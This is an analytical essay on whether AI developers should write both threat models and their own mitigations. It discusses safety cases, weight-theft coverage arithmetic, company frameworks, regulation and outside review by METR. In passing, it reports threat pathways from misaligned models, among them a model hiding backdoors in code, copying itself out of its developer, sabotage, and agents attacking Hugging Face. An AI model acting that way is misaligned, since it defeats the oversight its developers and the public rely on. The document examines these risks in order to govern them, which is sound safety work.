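# Should the Authors of AI Threat Models Also Design the Mitigations Meant to Answer Them?

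## Threat models, mitigations and safety cases

Companies that build advanced AI models increasingly have to explain why a model is safe enough to release. The explanation rests on a threat model and a set of mitigations. A threat model is a written account of who or what could cause a given harm with an AI system, by which steps and under which conditions. Mitigations, which developers often call safeguards, are measures meant to make the harm less likely or less severe. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), common threat models among the large developers concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. At most developers, the same organisation writes the threat model and designs the mitigations, but people disagree about whether it should.

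Suppose a company has trained a model and fears that someone will steal the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Anyone with a copy could run the model on their own computers, without the company's filters and monitoring. The security staff write a threat model with four scenarios, or routes from cause to harm. An attacker could trick an employee into revealing a password, exploit an unpatched server, get in through a supplier's software, or intercept the weights as they move between two data centres. All four scenarios involve remote hackers, so the company hardens its network. It then hires testers, who try each route and fail. Neither the threat model nor the tests cover a dishonest employee with a valid login who copies the weights to a portable drive.

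As a hypothetical example, if each of four remote routes carries a 2 per cent chance of theft per year and the hardened network removes nine tenths of it, the combined risk falls from about 8 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. This is the residual risk, the risk left after mitigations. But if the employee route, missing from the company's list, carries a 3 per cent chance and the network defences do nothing about it, the true residual risk is about 3.8 per cent, nearly five times what the company believes. Coverage, the share of scenarios that the mitigations stop, is four out of five, though the company's list shows four out of four. If the company spends another year on its network and halves the remaining remote risk, its reported risk falls by half while the true risk falls by about a tenth.

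If scenario *i* has a small probability *p*ᵢ and the mitigations remove a share *m*ᵢ of it, the residual risk is roughly the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *m*ᵢ) over all scenarios. A developer can only add up the scenarios on its list, so its total omits the same sum over the unlisted ones. Testing defences against the listed scenarios cannot estimate this omitted risk.

The company writes up its work as a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They took the definition from a 2007 UK Ministry of Defence standard, and later work on AI has widely borrowed it. In their account, a safety case has an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. Here the objective is to keep the chance of theft below 1 per cent a year. The argument is that a thief would have to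 use one of four routes and that all four are closed. The evidence is the testers' reports, and the scope is this model on these servers. The company reports a 0.8 per cent chance of theft, which meets the objective.

A real security team is unlikely to forget its own staff. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists them separately. A hardened network does little against them because, as *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains, outsiders must get past the perimeter, while insiders start with legitimate credentials and know the systems. But real lists are also much longer than four entries, and a missing entry would be much harder to spot in them than the omission of employees. Dan Lahav of the security company Irregular and co-authors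 at the research organisation RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 for the know-how behind a model, which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### Where the threat model enters the argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out an order of work that later authors built on. Developers first describe the system and the setting in which they want to release it. Then they break the vague claim that it "won't cause a catastrophe" into concrete threat models; one of the paper's examples is "AI system weights won't leave the server". After that, they argue only against the outcomes on that list.

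Weight theft comes up again in the next step, among the assumptions about deployment, where the developer has to justify that the weights are secure from human actors. Clymer and colleagues also describe control arguments, in which a developer claims that a dangerous model is safe because monitoring and restrictions prevent it from doing harm. These arguments require secure weights, because safeguards that run on the company's own servers have no effect on a stolen copy. Overlooking the employee therefore weakens more than one part of the invented company's safety case.

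Safety-case notation makes it easier to see how a gap in a threat model can go unnoticed. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) sketched an argument that an AI model is too weak to give dangerous help with cyberattacks. Their main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They support it with a narrower claim for each "risk model", their term for a combination of a threat actor, a harm vector and a target. In one risk model, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. For each risk model, the developer picks proxy tasks, which are hacking exercises that are safe to run, and checks whether the AI's scores stay under a threshold. Low scores support the main claim only if the risk models leave out nothing important.

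Goemans and colleagues give that condition its own box, as a side-claim attached to the argument. A developer can support it by citing risk modelling from authoritative third parties, or by having outsiders validate its own. Stating the condition helps reviewers see which assumption to question. Still, a reviewer of the stolen-weights case would see four branches with test results under each and a note that an expert considers four enough, but no mention of the employee. Goemans and colleagues say that questions such as whether a developer has found all the relevant risk models often stay open, and they call coping with such uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for these safety cases.

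Later sketches rely on much the same support. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) has developers break broad claims into testable ones with the help of threat modelling and expert review. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) includes a side-claim that the developer has identified all relevant failure modes, and offers threat modelling with expert input as evidence. This is close to circular, because the fact that threat modelling took place is used to support the claim that it found everything. If anything avoids the circularity, it is the expert input, so it matters who the experts are and whom they answer to.

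Goemans and colleagues would handle new kinds of attack without a list. The developer would monitor the model after release, revise the safety case when something new turns up, and keep a plan for taking the model offline. They add two defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine this step of the argument if true: harm could arrive faster than anyone can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The approach seems a poor fit for stolen weights in any case, because the developer cannot switch off a stolen copy.

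Reviewers sometimes catch omissions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's risk policy 10 per cent for how well it justified its exclusions. The policy covered cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, among other things, but left out loss of control over AI and automated AI research without giving a reason. Automated AI research is standard on other developers' lists, so a reader who has one of those lists can notice an omission that would otherwise be much easier to miss. Clymer and colleagues, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, think that safety arguments often lack important threat models and that evaluators may not notice.

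### The 2026 critique of these definitions

Safety cases existed for decades before their use for advanced AI took shape in papers from 2024. Specialists in older safety-critical industries have since reviewed those papers. One such review is *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from safety engineering and law at the University of York. They keep the core definition of a safety case, which they trace to the same ministry. They define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same definition. They match the AI term "threat model" to what engineers call a hazardous event, an event that can cause harm. This fits the threat models of Clymer and colleagues, which are only outcomes, such as weights leaving a server. It is too narrow for the stolen-weights case,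 where everyone had listed the event and the problem was who could cause it.

Their main complaint is about practice. In established industries, engineers develop a safety case alongside the system, from the first design to retirement. They identify hazards first, remove the ones they can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest, and record what remains. A named "risk owner" then accepts the residual risk or pays for more protection. Feakins and colleagues argue that in the AI literature, work on a safety case mostly starts once a model exists, with the question of whether it is safe to deploy. They fear this leads to "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a decision. This is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who do tell developers to start the safety case early and keep it up to date, though they give that advice little space, as Feakins and colleagues say. In the invented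 company, a risk owner has accepted a risk of 0.8 per cent, but nobody has accepted the other 3 per cent because nobody has seen it.

Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which hazards count. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. If a model has learned a subtly wrong goal and does harm on a smaller scale, it is unclear whether that is a hazard before the damage passes the limit. A list of hazards can omit a scenario because someone overlooked it or because the definition excludes it, and whoever writes the definition decides what to exclude.

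Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that classical safety cases assume engineers have analysed all the hazards. This is reasonable for a machine built to a precise specification, but developers discover what an AI model can do after training it, and keep discovering more after release. Whoever writes an AI threat model therefore has to keep revising it.

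It is not obvious whether these criticisms support having the same people write threat models and design mitigations. An outsider who arrives just before release is too late to identify hazards well if that work should be done alongside the designers from the first day. But if the list of hazards constantly needs new entries, having more people look for them should help.

### Five ways to divide the work

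Developers, outsiders and regulators could share the two jobs in at least five ways, here in order from least to most separation.

1. **One team does both.** The network engineers list the attacks and build the defences. This is joint authorship in its plainest form.
2. **Two teams in one company.** A group of threat analysts writes the list and the engineers build to it. Authorship is still joint at the level of the organisation, since both groups answer to the same executives. Buhl and colleagues recommend something similar, with different internal functions to create, review and stress-test a safety case, but their line runs between author and reviewer and leaves threat and defence on the same side.
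3. **The company writes both and an outsider reviews them.** The reviewer is an independent challenger, a person or body outside the author's reporting line whose task is to find faults. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer could commission such a review for its board. A good reviewer of the stolen-weights case asks about employees. A weaker one confirms that the four routes are closed.
4. **An outsider writes a second threat model.** The outsider starts from a blank page, and anyone can then lay the two lists side by side. Clymer and colleagues go further and want a third party to write a "risk case", which attacks the mitigations too, so that regulators in effect put the AI system on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence looked at risk cases and rejected them.
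5. **A regulator sets the threat and the company designs the defence.** This is separate authorship: the people who write the threat model neither design the mitigations nor answer to those who do. Regulators in other industries typically set the objective of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues note, such as a maximum yearly probability of a fatal accident. Setting the threat is a stronger step. The regulator would tell the company that its defences must hold against an employee with valid access, and the company could not leave that employee out.

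### Writing, testing and deciding

People debating independence can easily confuse three jobs: writing the threat model, testing the mitigations and deciding on release. The invented company's testers were outsiders who tried the four routes in their contract, and nothing suggests that they were careless or dishonest. An independent board would have done no better, because it would have seen a result of 0.8 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent, and approved the release.

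Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer produces the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator acts on it, though one body sometimes both reviews and decides. Lee and colleagues propose software tools with a similar division: a "builder" for developers, a "validator" for government bodies or accredited third parties, and a "registry" for long-term oversight. Both schemes leave the developer responsible for the threat model and the mitigations. Lee and colleagues' builder also imports the risk assessment and links each identified risk to a control.

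Red-teaming, in which a group plays the adversary, can involve both writing a threat model and testing against it. In one of the standard arguments that Clymer and colleagues describe, the red team thinks up strategies for causing harm and designs the tasks that test for them, so it writes part of the threat model. Other red teams test only the scenarios on a list they are given and are not allowed to add ones that the developer did not think of.

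Whether the same people write the threat model and design the mitigations is a separate question from who tests the mitigations or who approves release. A company can hire outside testers, give an independent board the final say on release, and still have the engineers who build the defences write the list of threats.

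## Who writes threat models and designs mitigations at AI companies today

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write their own threat models and design their own mitigations. They differ in who signs off internally, and in what outsiders can read and when.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic last updated the policy's web page on 2 December. Every three to six months, the company has to publish a Risk Report covering its threat models, the evidence about what its AI models can do, the mitigations and the residual risk.

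At Anthropic, internal subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues comment on it, looking mainly for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback as well. The report and comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies that officer as Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. The two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.

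They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

All of this is joint authorship. It looks most like the arrangement with two teams in one company, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether the same experts draft a threat model and build the safeguards, so a single team may do both for some risks.

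Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers both threat models and mitigations in one argument. The threat it discusses at greatest length is misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. It describes eight pathways by which such models could cause a catastrophe. In one, a model hides backdoors in code to benefit later models; in another, it copies itself out of the company and runs on its own. The report then argues that such harm is unlikely and that Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch much of it. One of the eight claims in the argument is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Goemans and colleagues wanted third parties to support such a claim, but here the people who drew up the pathways vouch for it themselves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi disputes the claim.

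Anthropic's risk documents do face some internal challenge. In another document under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic mentions a "Stress-Testing Team" that received the passages cut from the public version and was to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. The August report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude is an odd choice of reviewer because the threat being assessed is that it might deceive the company.

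The same company also decides how serious a threat must be before it has to defend against it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its security standard for protecting certain models against theft. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons scenarios behind the standard involved many people getting hold of an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. It believed the few employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk much.

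Anthropic considered dishonest employees and ruled many of them out of scope, unlike the invented company in the earlier example, which forgot them. The standard then required less of Anthropic's security staff. The argument for excluding these employees may well be right. But an outside reader can't easily tell whether the scope follows from the threat or from what the company can build, and when the same people write the threat model and design the mitigations, nobody else has to settle the question.

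More recently, in May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says the new wording more closely tracks the threat it is worried about. In the August report, the company accepts that its models may give relevant threat actors significant help, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve Risk Reports and also propose changes to the policy. The board approves those changes in consultation with the trust.

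### When Anthropic must let outsiders review its work

An external review is required only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. It crosses the threshold if either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation. For the acceleration test, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress, compared both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest progress it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the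 doubling, and likely that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide whether a report meets this definition.

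Anthropic therefore doesn't need outside review for a heavily redacted report on less capable models, or for a report on a highly capable model if it publishes nearly all of the report. Exempting the nearly complete report makes sense, since anyone can read and criticise it. Exempting the report on less capable models depends on Anthropic's own measurement of their capabilities, which is one of the things an outsider would want to check.

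If both conditions hold, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer the report, with only legally necessary redactions, within a week of sending it to the board and the trust. It asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements with the main claims, ways to reduce the risk, and whether the redactions were justified. Apart from confidentiality, Anthropic may not restrict what they publish. The process doesn't require reviewers to write their own threat model, so even when review is compulsory, the company writes both the threat model and the mitigations, and an outsider checks them.

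In April 2026, Anthropic also authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review, public or private, of a whole Risk Report or particular sections, whether or not the two conditions hold. The trust also approves the choice of reviewers.

When the August report came out, the trust had not used this power, as The Next Web and thezvi both pointed out. Outsiders did review parts of the report later. The reviewers came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models:

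- **Misalignment, 20 October.** Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither.
- **Automated research, 5 November.** For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had the private version and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so.

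Neither review covers the chapter on biological and chemical weapons, and both appeared about two to three months after the report. The veto over the misalignment review would also have broken the rules for a compulsory review. Both reviews were therefore voluntary, like the one METR had already carried out in May for part of the February report.

Anthropic had no duty to arrange outside reviews because it had estimated that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. The trigger is awkward because a company that underestimates its models will also conclude that the estimate needs no outside check.

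According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told US securities regulators on 10 November that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

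It's unclear whether this requires Anthropic to seek a review for its next Risk Report, due by about mid-February 2027. The duty applies to a *model* that crosses the threshold. On a strict reading, Anthropic could say it owes no review because its rate of progress, not any model in the report, met the threshold. But Anthropic also says it intends the threshold to reflect its definition of highly capable models, which suggests that a review would be required.

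Outside access has already gone beyond what the trigger requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. METR's access makes it better informed when it challenges the threat model, but METR does not write the threat model, and the public still sees only part of what METR learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the Risk Reports for their transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

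### OpenAI

OpenAI describes its process in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* is its own policy on severe risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union.

Under the newer framework, OpenAI develops the risk scenarios and threat models itself, drawing on internal research and, where it thinks this appropriate, on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. It then tests its models against those scenarios and assesses its safeguards as part of the same process. If residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added further mitigations. If the risk is acceptable, it records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop holding. This record gives anyone who later challenges the decision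 something specific to check.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on these decisions. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, staff prepare a report for the group that matches each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it. The group can ask for an independent expert opinion, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. In the 2026 version, outside experts also have an optional role, contributing "as available and appropriate". Neither version has an equivalent to Anthropic's narrow but compulsory review.

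OpenAI has also put the two jobs under one person. Its December 2025 job description for a Head of Preparedness covered capability evaluations, threat models and mitigations, and made the new head responsible for keeping the safeguards in line with the threat models. Several teams may do the work, but they share a boss well below the chief executive. OpenAI is therefore closer than Anthropic to having one team do both jobs.

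Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because governments hold some of the facts a private company would need to write a complete threat model. OpenAI writes that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and that it will engage with national security officials on how to assess the risk. But it plans to keep developing its own threat models for nuclear and radiological risks, so the officials seem more likely to advise on these models than to write them.

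### Google DeepMind and other developers

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. Staff set these levels by identifying the main foreseeable paths to such harm and then working out which abilities a model would need to follow them.

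When a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind develops safeguards and a safety case together, revising both as it tests the safeguards and does more threat modelling. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The reviewers are therefore separate from the people who write the safety case, but they work for the same company, and threat modelling and safeguard design are more closely linked than in Anthropic's published procedure. Google DeepMind is among the companies that keep both jobs in-house, and its arrangement falls between one team doing both and two separate teams.

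According to thezvi, Elon Musk said that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. If that is accurate, it's hard to say who at xAI would write a threat model, let alone who would challenge it.

Published commitments are thin across the industry. The December 2025 evaluation that gave one company 10 per cent for justifying its exclusions scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. Total scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Among other gaps, nearly all the developers lacked a systematic way to look for risks they did not already know about. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and some may do more in practice.

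### What the law requires

Legislators have started to name the kinds of harm that developers must consider, while leaving the detailed scenarios to the companies.

The EU's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and they write the scenarios for every risk.

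OpenAI's 2026 framework has exactly these four categories. A regulator can evidently get a company to list a threat without getting it to produce much of a threat model, as happened with one of the four, harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. A year later harmful manipulation was on its legal list, presumably because of the Code. But OpenAI calls its approach to the risk "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories but not yet for manipulation, which it expects to deal with largely by monitoring models after release.

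The Code is more specific about who checks the work. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models, unless a model is as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find qualified evaluators. They must also assign an executive who does not run research or product development to support and monitor risk management. Someone else, such as a head of internal audit, must provide assurance that the process works. These rules separate the people who monitor risk from those who build models, but they would still allow a single safety team to write the threat model and design the mitigations.

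California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less demanding. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and how they use third parties to assess both. When they release a new model, they must disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not require an independent audit, so a developer can comply by describing a small role for outsiders.

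SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's framework follows the definition closely. It uses the law's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and its description of loss of control includes conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Definitions like these establish which outcomes matter, but a legal duty to consider weight theft would not have led the invented company to include the dishonest employee on its list.

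Some developers want the law to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing, auditing, and evaluators embedded in companies, along with limits on the pace of AI development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must submit risk analyses and whether their safety arguments are good enough, though developers would still write the analyses.

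## The case for separate authors

The EU's Code of Practice and California's law both leave the threat model to the developer. Supporters of separate authorship think someone else should write it. They argue that everyone later judges the mitigations against the threat model, so engineers who write it for their own defences are setting the standard for their own work, and even honest engineers will tend to choose a standard their defences meet.

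The argument combines three mechanisms: memory, incentives and feasibility. They are worth separating because they call for different remedies.

Memory is the most innocent source of bias when the same people write the threat model and design the mitigations, because nobody intends it or gains from it. Engineers who have spent a year hardening a network against remote hackers will think of remote hackers when someone asks how a theft could happen. A colleague who has never seen the plan might think of a dishonest employee straight away, so this is a reason to find a different author, though not necessarily one outside the company.

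Incentives are harder to fix than forgetfulness. An author may remember every scenario and still leave some out, because the company can release its model sooner if the mitigation plan looks sufficient. A colleague who answers to the same executives feels the same pressure, so fixing the problem requires someone outside that reporting line.

Feasibility can affect how an author treats threats they already know about and take seriously. If no affordable defence would stop a foreign state that has recruited an employee, the author may be tempted to define that attacker as out of scope. This can be a sensible way to plan a budget, but the threat still belongs in the residual risk. At least readers can often detect this kind of omission, because the author may record it and give a reason. Anthropic, for example, stated that its security standard excludes sophisticated insiders, whatever its real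 motive for excluding them.

### How a planner's list can overstate coverage

In an invented example, exactly ten equally likely scenarios could lead to some harm, and the company's plan stops seven of them, so its true coverage is 70 per cent.

The planner now writes the threat model. The planner has a 0.9 probability of listing each of the seven scenarios that the plan stops, and a 0.4 probability of listing each of the other three. On average, the list contains 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 stopped scenarios and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 unstopped ones. Reported coverage is 6.3 out of 7.5, or 84 per cent. The company believes that about 16 per cent of the danger remains, but the true figure is 30 per cent.

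An outsider who hasn't seen the plan lists each scenario with probability 0.6. On average, the outsider lists 4.2 scenarios that the plan stops and 1.8 that it doesn't, so reported coverage is 70 per cent (4.2 out of 6). The outsider finds fewer scenarios than the planner but more of the ones the plan doesn't stop. The planner misses all three of those about 22 per cent of the time (0.6³) and then reports perfect coverage, compared with about 6 per cent for the outsider (0.4³).

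More generally, suppose the plan stops a share *s* of equally likely scenarios, and an author lists stopped scenarios with probability *a* and unstopped ones with probability *b*. Reported coverage is then roughly *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, this gives the true figure, *s*. Otherwise only their ratio matters, so a more diligent planner who raised the two probabilities to 0.99 and 0.44 would list more scenarios and still report 84 per cent.

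Memory and incentives both lower *b* relative to *a*, while feasibility removes scenarios altogether. If the original planner also rules one of the three gaps out of scope, reported coverage rises to 89 per cent, even though the defences have not changed.

The outsider in the example misses four scenarios in ten, but overlooks scenarios the plan stops and scenarios it doesn't stop equally often. The estimated proportion of scenarios the plan stops is therefore correct on average. This would hold even for an outsider who found only three scenarios in ten, although any single estimate from such a short list could be far off. Outsiders can also list threats that aren't real, but that mistake mostly wastes the company's time and money.

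An outsider's errors might still line up with the plan's gaps. Some scenarios go unstopped because they are hard for anyone to imagine, and an outsider with the same training as the planner may overlook the same things. If the outsider lists each stopped scenario with probability 0.7 and each unstopped one with probability 0.4, reported coverage is 80 per cent, and most of the advantage is lost. So the outsider has to think differently from the planner as well as work somewhere else, and probably shouldn't read the company's plan first. Even an accurate estimate of coverage doesn't close the gaps that the outsider misses, which is one reason to combine the two lists.

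The probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 are made up. If real planners list threats to their own plans almost as readily as they list threats they have dealt with, this part of the case for separate authors is weak.

### Leveson on confirmation bias

Engineers were arguing about this long before anyone wrote a safety case for an AI model. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) calls Nancy Leveson probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), Leveson objects that they invite confirmation bias, because someone whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe, and can nearly always find some. Leveson would have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

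The standard cautionary tale is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After a Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and concluded that the safety case had "missed the key dangers".

People who favour safety cases concede part of Leveson's point. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of the method as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept confirmation bias as a credible risk. Habli later worked on the York review, which found that AI developers mostly start their safety cases once a model exists, so that criticism may apply to AI even though it was unfair to older industries. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and writes that researchers have shown an unbiased safety case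 to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. If so, telling authors to be careful won't do much to prevent bias.

Andrew Rae wrote on a mailing list for safety engineers that Leveson also worries that safety cases lead regulators to adopt the authors' mindset when they should be playing an adversarial role. In the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why, in that case, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a participant on the same list reported seeing no systematic bias among the assessors, and said that some companies present the same case for the same equipment in both settings.

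This evidence is informal, but it counts against the idea that safety cases make assessors worse. It is less useful for deciding who should write the threat model, since even a fair assessor can miss what the author left out. Comparing assessors in the two settings also won't reveal a bias they share.

Leveson's remedy is to change the goal of the analysis, which isn't quite separate authorship either. A company could tell its own engineers to spend a month trying to prove their system unsafe, but they would have the same memories and the same employer. Separate authors are one way to get people who can pursue that goal wholeheartedly.

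### METR and Cotra on outside assessments

In AI, the closest thing to a campaign for separate authors comes from people who have reviewed developers' work and found the role too narrow. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had access to non-public evidence, asked Anthropic staff follow-up questions and disputed parts of the company's reasoning. But Anthropic supplied the list of nine pathways by which its models might sabotage human efforts and contribute to a later catastrophe. METR judged Anthropic's argument about each pathway and agreed that low risk on all nine meant low sabotage risk overall.

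When METR published the review, it distinguished criticising a developer's case from building an independent case for risk or safety. It thought third parties should also build independent cases, and that their threat models might differ from the developer's.

Industry descriptions of outside assessment only partly provide for separate authors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents several leading developers, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods and supply extra expertise. It describes a confirmatory assessment as one that checks whether the developer's own assessment is accurate, complete and well reasoned, and a "robustness" assessment as one that examines claims about the model's safety using different methods. The second kind is more independent, but an outsider using entirely new methods may still test only claims that somebody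 has already made.

METR now asks questions of its own. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that outsiders investigate three things inside each developer:

- what has gone wrong with the developer's AI agents so far, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment
- whether those agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them
- how much AI is speeding up the developer's progress

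A developer could ask all of these questions, but whether training has hidden the evidence is an awkward one for a company to raise, because a bad answer would undermine its other reassuring results. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, although companies give it free access to their models.

METR has also moved from single companies to the whole industry. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR announced that it would try to produce the first comprehensive assessments of near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot. Outside authors evidently have their own incentives, since METR admits that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

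In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing" developers is premature. She says that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore thinks outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence, by coming up with hypotheses about what could go wrong and finding creative ways to test them, as scientists do.

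In the stolen-weights example, a verifier would have no claim about employees to check, but an investigator who started by asking how the weights could get out might well think of employees.

Cotra also argues from incentives. Outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they stand to gain much less from faster development than a company's staff do. Cotra expects the industry to arrive at standards that trade speed against safety very differently if these scientists are involved.

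Outside evaluators may be wrong, so Cotra wants them to show their evidence. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, hardly anyone can tell whether the investigation was any good. Publishing methods and findings lets other scientists spot incompetent evaluators and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra accepts that disclosure can't be complete. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code behind the analysis.

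Neither METR nor Cotra wants to stop developers from writing threat models, and Cotra thinks companies should publish far more evidence themselves. METR's and Cotra's proposals most resemble the arrangement in which an outsider writes a second threat model, so they support separate authorship as an addition to the company's work. Examples of systems in which the designers don't write the official threat assessment have to come from outside AI.

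### Validated threats in US defence procurement

When the US military buys a new aircraft or satellite, a programme office manages the design and the budget but doesn't write the main assessment of the threats the system will face. For major programmes, that assessment is the Validated On-line Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report.

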